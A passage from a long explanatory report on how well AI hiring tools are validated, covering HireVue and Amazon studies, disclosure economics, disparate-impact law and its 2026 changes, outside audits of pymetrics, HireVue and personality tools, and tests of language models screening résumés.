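| Customer service, retail call centre | Quality score from supervisors and customers | 165 | 0.23 |
| Customer service, insurance call centre | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance, manufacturing | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
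| Customer service, insurance call centre | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The uncorrected weighted average is 0.24. Four of the five studies are predictive, the outcomes come from real jobs, and the results are very consistent. This is much better evidence than most vendors offer. But the paper concludes that the software works "across a wide variety of jobs and industries", even though four of its five samples come from call centres, where the work is mostly talking. A tool that scores speech might do worse for warehouse staff or accountants. The lowest figure is for maintenance workers, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The analyses were also not registered in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether there were other, less successful studies.

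The fairest comparison is with structured interviews scored by people, which average 0.32 before correction, according to Liff and colleagues. On that evidence, the software predicts somewhat less well than a trained interviewer and costs far less. It could still be an improvement for an employer whose recruiters now chat with candidates on the phone. The comparison is indirect because nobody scored the same interviews by hand in these five samples.

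*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, an Amazon study, reports weaker results. Amazon's software scored spoken answers in a job simulation, and its scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of current employees at 0.08 to 0.21 before correction and 0.17 to 0.25 after. The study also reports how much the new score adds to the tests an employer already uses, a question vendors rarely raise. The score explained another 2.8% of the variation in ratings, a small gain that may still be worthwhile for a company that hires on Amazon's scale.

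Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, is more enthusiastic, concluding from nearly 20 studies that machine learning predicts job performance at least as well as existing procedures. That seems right compared with ability tests (0.16 uncorrected) but too generous compared with structured interviews (0.32). Campion makes an exception for personality, because software can produce scores that agree with personality questionnaires, but researchers have not yet shown that these scores predict performance. For example, *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, used 1,073 mock interviews, which did not lead to jobs where performance could be measured.

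None of these results carries over to a chatbot that an employer asks to rate a candidate's "fit", because such a tool works differently and needs its own study. HireVue and Amazon used BERT, an older kind of language model, and trained their scoring on human ratings of spoken answers, from interviews in HireVue's case and from a job simulation in Amazon's. Campion also warns that any narrative a candidate supplies may now be the work of AI. A correlation measured when people composed their own answers may therefore no longer hold.

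### Does the score work equally well for everyone?

A hiring tool can have a good overall correlation between its scores and job performance yet work for only some applicants, a problem called differential validity. For example, an interview tool's scores might correlate with performance at 0.35 among native English speakers but at 0.05 among everyone else, perhaps because the transcription software garbles unfamiliar accents. If nine in ten people in the study are native speakers, the overall correlation will be about 0.32, and the impact ratio may look fine too, even though the tool predicts performance little better than chance for the remaining tenth.

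A score can also predict equally well within each group and still be unfair to one of them. Suppose women who score 60 perform as well as men who score 70. The tool then underestimates women, and a single passing score will reject some women who would have done better than some of the men it accepts. Psychologists call this predictive bias. SIOP's Principles call on employers to check for it and, as Raghavan and colleagues note, explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. US discrimination law starts with whether groups pass at different rates, so a tool can meet either standard and fail the other.

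Checking for either problem requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.30 in one group and 0.10 in another, a study needs about 360 people in each group. Each of HireVue's five samples had fewer than 360 people in total. Liff and colleagues compared the groups' average scores and found small differences, but their research questions did not include whether the scores predict equally well for each group. The Amazon study tested for predictive bias and found none. A vendor that reports "no evidence" of differential validity should say how many people it studied in each group, because with 50 in each it would probably have missed even a large difference.

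### What a reader needs in order to judge a claim

SIOP (2024) sets minimum criteria for AI-based assessments. Among other things, scores should be consistent and measure something job-related, and vendors should document every step of development and scoring so that others can verify it. An outsider who wants to judge a claim that scores predict performance can manage with less than the full file, but would need at least these items:

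1. The job, and how the vendor established what it requires.
2. The version of the tool, what it takes in, and how the employer used the score.
3. The outcome, who measured it, and how long after hiring.
4. The number of people, whether they were applicants or current employees, and when and where they worked.
5. Whether the scores influenced who got the job, and whether the people rating performance had seen them.
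6. The correlation before any correction, with its confidence interval, and each correction separately.
7. Whether the vendor tested the tool on people whose data it had not used to build it.
8. The correlation for each group, any over- or underestimation of its performance, and the group's size.
9. How well the employer's previous method predicted the same outcome, or what the tool added to it.
10. Who ran the study, who paid for it, and what other studies of the tool found, including the disappointing ones.

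## Why is evidence of validity so seldom published?

In theory, vendors with good tools should publish most of the items on that list voluntarily. The argument goes back to two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*. Both economists considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers who don't know. They concluded that most sellers won't stay silent for long, because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

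### Five vendors

Suppose five vendors sell hiring tools with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and employers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no vendor publishes anything, employers expect the average and pay 3 for every tool. The vendors at 4 and 5 are then paid less than their tools are worth, so they publish their validation studies and collect 4 and 5. Employers now know that the remaining tools have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and will pay only 2 for each. So the vendor at 3 publishes too. The last two tools average 1.5, so the vendor at 2 also publishes. The last vendor has nothing to gain by publishing, but employers can already work out that its tool has a quality of 1.

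Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked in hiring software, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. The theory can account for one or two silent vendors out of 18, but in 2019 Raghavan and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 had no information about validation on their websites.

One possible explanation is that proof costs money. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proving it costs c. A vendor of quality q then earns q − c if it publishes. If every vendor below some cut-off t stays silent, the silent vendors have an average quality of t/2, and employers pay them that much. A vendor exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

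t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.2, vendors with quality below 0.4 stay silent, which is 40% of them. If it costs 0.5, nobody publishes. Silence is still a bad sign in this version, but a weaker one, because a vendor at 0.39 looks the same as a vendor at 0.01.

The silent share depends on the cost relative to how much employers will pay for quality. If they pay only half as much for each unit of quality, the cut-off doubles to 4c, and at a cost of 0.2 the silent share rises from 40% to 80%. The hiring market is probably closer to this second case, since an employer that mainly wants to save time may not pay much extra for a tool that predicts well.

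### Where hiring software departs from the theory

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers can keep quiet but can't lie. Hiring vendors can also make claims that nobody can check. A vendor of quality 1 can call its tool "highly valid" as easily as a vendor of quality 5 can, so the phrase doesn't help buyers tell the two apart. Publishing real numbers can even put a vendor at a disadvantage. A recruiter who compares two brochures may well be more impressed by HireVue's 0.69 correlation with human ratings than by its 0.24 correlation with performance at work.

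The theory also applies only if sellers know the quality of their own products, and many hiring vendors don't. To find out, they need their customers' data on employee performance, but Raghavan and colleagues point out that many companies don't keep such data in comprehensive and accessible form. One vendor audited by the ICO had never formally assessed its system's accuracy.

Vendors that have never tested their tools also make it easier for vendors with poor results to stay silent. Suppose there are ten vendors. Five have never run a study, and their average quality is 3. The other five have run studies and know their quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. If the two lowest keep quiet and the other three publish, the seven silent vendors have an average quality of 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. Employers therefore value a silent vendor's tool at 2.6, which is higher than the two lowest would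 be valued if they published. Unravelling stops there, even though every employer has reasoned perfectly and publishing costs nothing.

Real buyers don't reason perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player, the receiver, or withhold it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, just as a vendor gains when buyers think highly of its product.

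Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. If receivers guess 2.5 whenever they see nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 do best by staying silent. Those two numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guesses are one point too high on average. The senders in the experiment who stayed silent were therefore choosing sensibly, given the receivers they faced.

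Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers had no repeated feedback. Players of a laboratory game can get feedback within seconds, while employers wait months to see how new staff perform, so employers may learn more slowly than the players did. But some employers, evidently including Amazon, have psychologists on staff who know what to ask for. A VoxEU summary of this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

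The theory also covers what sellers tell buyers privately. Raghavan and colleagues note that clients, who want to hire qualified people, may expect or demand validation studies from vendors. Some unravelling may therefore happen in sales meetings without appearing on a website, which would make the 13 blanks weaker evidence against the theory than they look. But this doesn't help applicants. They don't buy the software, so a vendor loses no sales by telling them nothing.

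### Why equal pass rates come first

American law does not fill the gap, because it requires employers to validate a test only when the test has an unequal effect. This rule dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The ruling created the disparate impact doctrine, under which employers can defend such requirements by showing that they are related to the job.

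The Uniform Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and say that employers need not conduct validity studies "where no adverse impact results". An employer can therefore comply either by gathering evidence that the test predicts performance or by making sure that groups pass at similar rates, which is usually much cheaper. The Guidelines also list what a validation report must contain. The Justice Department counts 34 essential items for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. An employer that meets these requirements must keep the evidence available but doesn't have to publish it.

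Psychologists used to equalise pass rates by scoring people within their own group. The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery from the 1940s, and later reported each score as a percentile among Black, Hispanic or other test-takers, so that an employer could take the highest-scoring 10% of each group. The Justice Department challenged this method in 1986 as disparate treatment. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended continuing with it, because minority applicants would otherwise be wrongly rejected more often, but Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

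Vendors now change the model instead of the scores, by removing inputs correlated with group membership or giving them less weight. The finished model scores everyone by the same formula, so it avoids the kind of disparate treatment that ended within-group scoring. Raghavan and colleagues compare this method to what computer scientists call disparate learning processes, techniques that limit group differences during training.

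Suppose a tool adds together the results of two games, one testing memory and the other reaction time. The results of the two games are unrelated to each other, and each correlates with job performance at 0.20. Groups A and B do equally well on memory, but A averages 0.8 standard deviations higher on reaction time. If scores follow bell curves:

| | Both games | Memory game only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with performance | 0.28 | 0.20 |
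| Group A's selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Group B's selection rate | 8% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Under the Guidelines, an employer would have to validate the version with both games, which predicts performance better, but could use the memory game alone without any evidence that memory matters in the job.

The loss of accuracy is often smaller in practice, because when a model has thousands of inputs, the remaining ones can contain much of the same information. HireVue and pymetrics both said in 2019 that removing inputs can greatly reduce adverse impact with little effect on accuracy. Removing an input may not reduce accuracy at all if the input was useless, as a history of playing high-school lacrosse probably was. In HireVue's worked example, the correlation with human ratings fell by only 0.03, but it would take a validation study to show how much the change affected predictions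 of job performance.

Once the gap in pass rates between groups has gone, how to validate becomes what Raghavan and colleagues call "a business decision rather than a legal imperative". Vendors have a second legal reason to work on pass rates, because an employer using a valid tool can still lose in court if there is a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one used to be slow and expensive, but a vendor whose model has many inputs can now test alternatives at almost no cost, and an employer whose vendor didn't do so may face legal trouble. The law gives vendors no comparable reason to check whether a tool with equal pass rates predicts anything.

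### What vendors can say in their defence

Apart from protecting trade secrets, one respectable reason for vendors to publish little is that the data belong to their clients. The data include sales figures and performance reviews, and a client may not want competitors to know how well its staff perform. This is a good reason to withhold the records, but it hardly applies to a correlation and a sample size. HireVue's 2021 white paper gave both for six jobs, identifying the employers only by type of work.

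Another reason is that a vendor that builds a new model for each client has no single result to report. Some vendors in the 2019 review even offered to measure a candidate's fit with a particular team, and a team of, say, eight people is far too small for a validation study. Such a vendor could still publish the spread of results across its clients, including the number for whom it has none. That would be more useful to a buyer than one success story, although it would be less flattering to the vendor.

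The most awkward reason is that plaintiffs can use what vendors publish. If a vendor reports a correlation of 0.10 between its tool's scores and job performance, a rejected applicant's lawyer will quote it to argue that the tool isn't useful enough to justify the disparity it causes. If a vendor reports that a revised model reduced the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, the lawyer can argue that the employer should have used the revised model. Those lawsuits would target the vendor's customers, so the vendor has a strong commercial reason to keep such results private. It may even prefer not to run the study, although without one, an employer whose tool causes a disparity has little evidence to justify it in court.

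These reasons apply most strongly to disappointing results, so the results that vendors do publish are probably better than average, like the numbers that senders chose to show in the experiment.

### The federal retreat in 2026

The legal situation is changing quickly. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went much further in an opinion written for EEOC chair Andrea Lucas.

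The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its account, an employer that has to validate any test with unequal results will be tempted to balance the results instead. Raghavan and colleagues saw vendors doing something close to this, but they worried that vendors would neglect other kinds of bias, such as differential validity, while the Office objects to the balancing itself.

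Under the opinion, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related", and an employer need only show that a test is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Only practices with no plausible connection to the job could lead to liability. Hiring software can meet this standard very easily. For example, without testing anyone, a vendor can plausibly claim that quick reactions help in a fast-paced job. An employer that expects to answer only to federal agencies would therefore have almost no legal reason to pay for a validation study.

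The opinion may also discourage de-biasing. It describes even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". It doesn't discuss software, but deleting a model's inputs to narrow a racial gap seems to fit that description. If vendors stop deleting them, their tools may predict slightly better but pass racial groups at less equal rates. At least some vendors would also have a reason to say less publicly about how they adjust their models.

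National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, however, that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination aside. The statute still requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", and courts can read those words more strictly than the Justice Department does. So if vendors leave larger gaps in pass rates between groups, employers could need validation evidence more often. They might not realise it, though, because the opinion also makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, and an employer that stops comparing pass rates won't notice a gap until someone sues.

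The EEOC is trying to withdraw the Guidelines, and its regulatory agenda splits the work into two rulemakings. National Law Review reported that the one covering how to validate a test was already at the final-rule stage, with action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other covers record-keeping, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The proposed rescission had reached the White House for review by October, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December.

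Withdrawal would change less than it might appear to. EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only about procedure, records and reports. Its guidance on validation therefore only interprets the statute, which would remain in force. Other agencies could also keep applying the Guidelines. In a private lawsuit, the applicant would still have to show a disparity first, so a vendor could still avoid the question of validity by equalising pass rates. Employers would mainly lose an official description of what counts as an adequate validation study. If the record-keeping part is withdrawn too, some employers may keep fewer of the records they need to calculate pass rates.

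On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending another source of data, the workforce reports it has collected since 1966. Employers with at least 100 staff must report every year how many people they employ in each type of job, by race and sex. The EEOC estimates that the reports take employers about 5.2 million hours a year and cost them about $273 million, and it sees little practical use for them in enforcement. The EEOC (2026) also says that collecting such data without any specific allegation may violate the Constitution. The vote opened a period for public comment.

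These reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. Ending them would affect validation only indirectly. An agency can see from the reports that a company employs far fewer women than similar companies, and then ask how it chooses its staff. Under the proposal, the EEOC could still demand records when investigating a particular charge, but it would depend even more on complaints from applicants, who rarely know enough to make one. Seyfarth reported that when Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as useful for disparate impact purposes, Lucas replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

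The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks all this removes a protection that helps ensure hiring screens reflect what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says that under civil rights law, any screening device must face the question "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That is true of a tool that passes groups at unequal rates, and employers with such tools will have less reason to ask the question if federal agencies stop asking it. But the vendors' websites from 2019, when the old approach was still in force, suggest that many had found a way to avoid the question. Title VII did not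 require a validation study for a tool with equal pass rates then, and it still does not.

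## What can an accurate disclosure tell a reader, and what have outside tests added?

A reader may learn almost nothing from a vendor's statement that its tool is "validated", even if the statement is true. The statement is evidence of a working tool only if vendors whose tools work are more likely to make it than vendors whose tools don't.

### How far a statement should move a reader

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 30% of hiring tools are valid, and vendors say "validated" about 90% of the valid tools and 80% of the others. The 80% needn't involve any lying. A vendor may mean that its software agrees with human raters, or that it once ran a study, without mentioning that the correlation was 0.05. Out of 1,000 tools, 300 are valid and 270 of those carry the claim, as do 560 of the other 700. The chance that a tool with the claim is valid is therefore:

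270 ÷ (270 + 560) = 0.33

The reader started at 30% and is now at 33%. Now suppose that vendors publish a full study report, with the job, the outcome, the number of people and the uncorrected correlation, for 60% of the valid tools and 5% of the others. That makes 180 valid tools with a report and 35 others:

180 ÷ (180 + 35) = 0.84

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the statement accompanies a valid tool than an invalid one. The ratio is about 1.1 for the word "validated" (90 ÷ 80) and 12 for the report (60 ÷ 5). Any vendor can write the word, but to publish a full report, the vendor of a tool that predicts nothing has to either disclose a poor result or make up a better one.

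If only 5% of tools were valid to begin with, even the same full report would raise a tool's chance of being valid to just 39%. A tool without a report may still be valid. With the original figures, the chance is 15%, because 40% of valid tools don't have a report.

Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages. That would require finding out which tools are valid without relying on vendors' claims.

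### True figures that mislead

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular question, so strong evidence of equal pass rates may be no evidence of validity. For example, a tool that picks applicants at random has zero validity, but with many applicants its impact ratio should be close to 1. Its vendor could therefore publish an accurate bias audit with excellent results.

With few applicants, even the random tool can look unfair by chance. If 50 people from each of two groups apply and everyone has a 20% chance of passing, the lower pass rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one more than half the time. A ratio from a small sample is therefore weak evidence for or against fairness, and a vendor with many small samples can choose which one to show.

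Adding up employers causes a different problem. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

Each employer's results violate the four-fifths rule, but the combined figure easily satisfies it. Most of group B applied to employer 1, which passes a larger share of applicants, while most of group A applied to employer 2. The combined figure therefore doesn't show the difference in how the tool treated the two groups.

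Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has. If employer 1 passed 60% of both groups and employer 2 passed 20% of both, but four-fifths of group B applied to employer 1 and four-fifths of group A to employer 2, the pooled pass rates would be 28% for group A and 52% for group B, a ratio of 0.54. A reader who has only the pooled totals can't tell whether pooling has hidden a gap or created one. This matters for New York City's bias audits, which may combine several employers' data.

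### pymetrics lets in the auditors

A reader has more reason to believe a document if an outsider has checked it. In 2020, pymetrics and HireVue, two of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues had reviewed, paid outsiders for such checks.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the pymetrics audit. A client asks its best current employees in a role, typically 50 to 100 people, to play twelve games. Software then learns how their play differs from other people's and looks for applicants who play similarly. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate group of more than 10,000 past players who have stated their gender and ethnicity. The company promises that every released model satisfies the four-fifths rule whether the employer passes the top 50% or the top 30% of applicants.

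The auditors, computer scientists at Northeastern University, asked five questions about that promise: whether the code calculated the impact ratio correctly, whether the models took demographic data as input, whether a client could deliberately get a biased model past the test, whether staff could do so by mistake, and whether pymetrics' data cleaning distorted the results. They had the source code, six notebooks from recent client projects, and one more project with its data.

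The code was correct, and the models used no demographic data. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated data about employees. A real client could cheat by, for example, having one person play the games 50 times as 50 different employees. The software sometimes removed the bias, and when it didn't, the model failed the test and could not proceed. The protection against staff errors or misconduct was weaker, because nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered these safeguards reasonable.

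The most interesting check was on data cleaning, which someone reading a vendor's website would be unlikely to ask about. When a player skips a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the typical value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so filling gaps this way could have skewed the test. They tried other ways of filling them, and the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every passing score up to the top 20%.

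This is strong evidence about one promise. It is also much better than a vendor's own word, because the contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. But pymetrics and the auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. Leaving out these combinations can hide large differences. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white men and Black women but 30% of Black men and white women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women then pass at equal rates, as do Black and white applicants, but the ratio between the subgroup pass rates is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

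The audit also did not cover whether the games measure anything real or whether what they measure matters in a job. The auditors wrote that they couldn't judge this as computer scientists. They had seen a confidential presentation of pymetrics' validation studies and urged the company to publish the results. A game that predicts nothing about job performance could therefore have passed the audit. The *pymetrics audit result whitepaper* limits the finding to compliance with pymetrics' own interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines.

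An obvious objection is that pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors. Wilson and colleagues reply that the pymetrics staff contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. Pymetrics paid the university, not the auditors personally, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors also argue that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as independent.

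They explain the narrow scope by pointing out that an auditor needs a written standard to audit against, and pymetrics had one. They add that pymetrics might have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to equalise results between groups that the regulations don't recognise. That may well be true, but the vendor's existing commitments still determined what the public could learn.

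*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountable AI done well. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines the early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, argues that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own" without standards and a regulator to enforce them. These positions are compatible because, in Bovens's terms, the auditors could question the company and judge its answers, which is more than a reader of a white paper can do, but only on subjects the company had agreed to.

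### HireVue and the ethical matrix

HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, to audit its software. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit took place in April and May 2020 and covered one use of one product line, the ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. The assessments used recorded answers and games to score applicants on eight competencies. In the use ORCAA audited, the top-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person looked at the rest.

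ORCAA describes its audit as an extended conversation, a very different method from Northeastern's. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the tool could fail, and arranged their answers in a grid it calls an ethical matrix. It then worked with HireVue on a list of remedies.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue found problems that a test of code might have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue now has the software score those answers too, which closed the gap in how often candidates' videos went to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not report how the software scored these answers, but "I don't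 know" is unlikely to score well.

HireVue's data also suggested that some groups were more likely to give up partway through an assessment. An impact ratio that counts only completed assessments would leave those people out. After the audit, a HireVue executive told Fortune that minority candidates may need more explicit encouragement to keep going (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021).

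ORCAA assessed validity by asking whether the software predicts the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It answered "they do" but gave no correlation or sample size. This is the same kind of evidence as HireVue's figure of 0.69, and it doesn't show whether high scorers do better work. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments, which are the ones that predict outcomes such as sales. It also reported no actual impact ratios and took HireVue's word on which remedies were complete.

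ORCAA was open about all this. It wrote that its work "was not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall. HireVue was less careful. Its press release quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and called the case representative. In its blog post *Industry leadership*, the company wrote that ORCAA had audited "a representative pre-built assessment". HireVue may have meant only that the assessment was typical of its ready-made ones, but a customer who bought a custom assessment could easily have thought that the audit covered it.

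In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reported that the company had stopped in March 2020, after its research showed that better language analysis had made applicants' words more predictive. According to ORCAA's audit report, new models no longer used visual data, but in December 2020 HireVue was still removing it from older models as each came up for its annual review. Some applicants may therefore have had their faces analysed well after March 2020.

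ORCAA says HireVue deserves credit for commissioning an independent audit, since most companies don't and nobody had required it to. ORCAA adds that documented software is easier to audit than the private judgements of individual recruiters. Fortune suggested that HireVue may have wanted partly to limit bad publicity. Vendors with bad tools probably have the same motive, so a vendor's decision to commission an audit is weaker evidence that its tool is good. A vendor that can pick the product, the questions and the auditor can usually find an audit it will pass.

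HireVue also had the psychologist Richard Landers compare its standard video and game assessments with best practice in his profession, and it published a summary (HireVue, 2020). According to its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), HireVue now commissions such audits routinely. The number of audits matters less to a reader than whether any of them measured how well high-scoring candidates later performed at work.

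### Two personality tools and $3,000

Researchers can sometimes avoid negotiating with a vendor by buying its product. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer people's personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI claimed accuracy "between 80-100%" and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither explained how it had measured this.

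The researchers had no data on job performance, so they tested whether the tools gave the same person roughly the same score twice, as a valid measure of personality should. They recruited 94 graduate students, mostly in computing and engineering, changed things that should not matter, such as the file format, and correlated the two sets of scores. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, psychologists usually want a correlation of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

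| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| Adding a LinkedIn link to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | as low as 0.09 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The ranges cover the different personality traits. Two students' scores for "Steadiness" on Crystal rose from about 30 to about 60 when the researchers submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and two others' scores fell by about half. The last row is the weakest evidence against the tools, since people do edit their profiles. In Humantic AI's results for LinkedIn links and for profiles against résumés, the two scorings were also about four months apart.

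The researchers found that if a résumé contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI permanently connected the two. When they then submitted a document containing only the email address, it received the same personality score as before. In one case, Humantic AI connected a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

Rhea and colleagues conclude that the tools cannot count as valid for high-stakes decisions, which is right by the professional standard they chose. But the numbers don't quite prove that the scores are useless. In the standard theory of testing, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the correlation between repeated measurements of that score. The ceiling is therefore √0.23, or 0.48, for Crystal's least stable trait and √0.09, or 0.30, for Humantic AI's. A correlation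 of 0.48 would be an excellent result for a hiring test. The audit does establish that an employer who compares some applicants' résumés with others' LinkedIn profiles, as both products allow, is partly ranking people by which document they sent.

A week into the tests, Humantic AI noticed them and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, which meant giving up a chance to see the model and its training data. They also had no access to the vendors' other customers, and they didn't test the "match" scores that employers use to rank people. The Northeastern auditors, by contrast, could see the code but had promised not to examine certain subjects.

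### The British regulator's audits

A regulator can ask several companies for internal access and ask them all the same questions. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited vendors of recruitment tools with their consent. *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024) reports that its staff read policies and design documents, interviewed technical employees and inspected evidence. They made 296 recommendations, of which the vendors accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

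One vendor with a large database of potential candidates told the public that it kept profiles for one year. The auditors found that the year restarted whenever a profile changed, so the vendor kept most of its database indefinitely. Its public notice described the rule fairly, but readers could not have learned of this effect from it. The vendor had also tried to separate its training and testing data, but could not clearly explain how it kept them apart.

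The auditors also found that several vendors measured bias by guessing applicants' gender or ethnicity, often from a name, instead of asking for it. The ICO judged these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Wrong guesses also tend to make a tool look fairer. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If the vendor assigns one in five people in each group to the wrong group, it will see pass rates of 47% and 38%. The measured ratio is then 0.81, and the vendor can report in good faith that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

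These audits concerned data protection law, so they provide less evidence about whether the tools pick good employees. The ICO found that vendors usually compared the software's output with "expected results", which may have nothing to do with job performance. It told vendors that being better than random is usually not good enough if the software makes decisions without a human. Its report doesn't name the companies, so an employer can't use it to choose between them. The ICO also left out generative AI, which many newer tools use.

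### Language models that read résumés

Most recent outside research is on language models, because anyone can get access to them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of whether the models choose well. Nobody can say for certain which of two real applicants is better, so the researchers made pairs of résumés in which the better one was known. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they had AI write a résumé that met every requirement. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A sensible screener should always prefer the résumé with more of what the employer asked for. The models could also decline to choose.

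| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 98% to 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% to 67% | 73% to 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% to 59% | 86% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 76% to 88% |

Most cells have two figures because two different AI systems wrote the résumés. For most of the nine models tested, more than 80% of the errors were failures to choose. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, because 65% of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate. The newer and larger models generally did best, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models probably make fewer mistakes. But accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used real résumés from an internet forum.

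Castleman and colleagues test whether a model detects that an applicant lacks a qualification the employer asked for. They call this measure "criterion validity", but psychologists use that term for how closely test scores track an outcome such as job performance, which the study didn't measure. A model that fails the test is unlikely to be a good screener, but one that passes might still not predict job performance, because employers can ask for the wrong qualifications.

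The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed only in signs of race and gender. The right answer was to decline to choose. On software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups.

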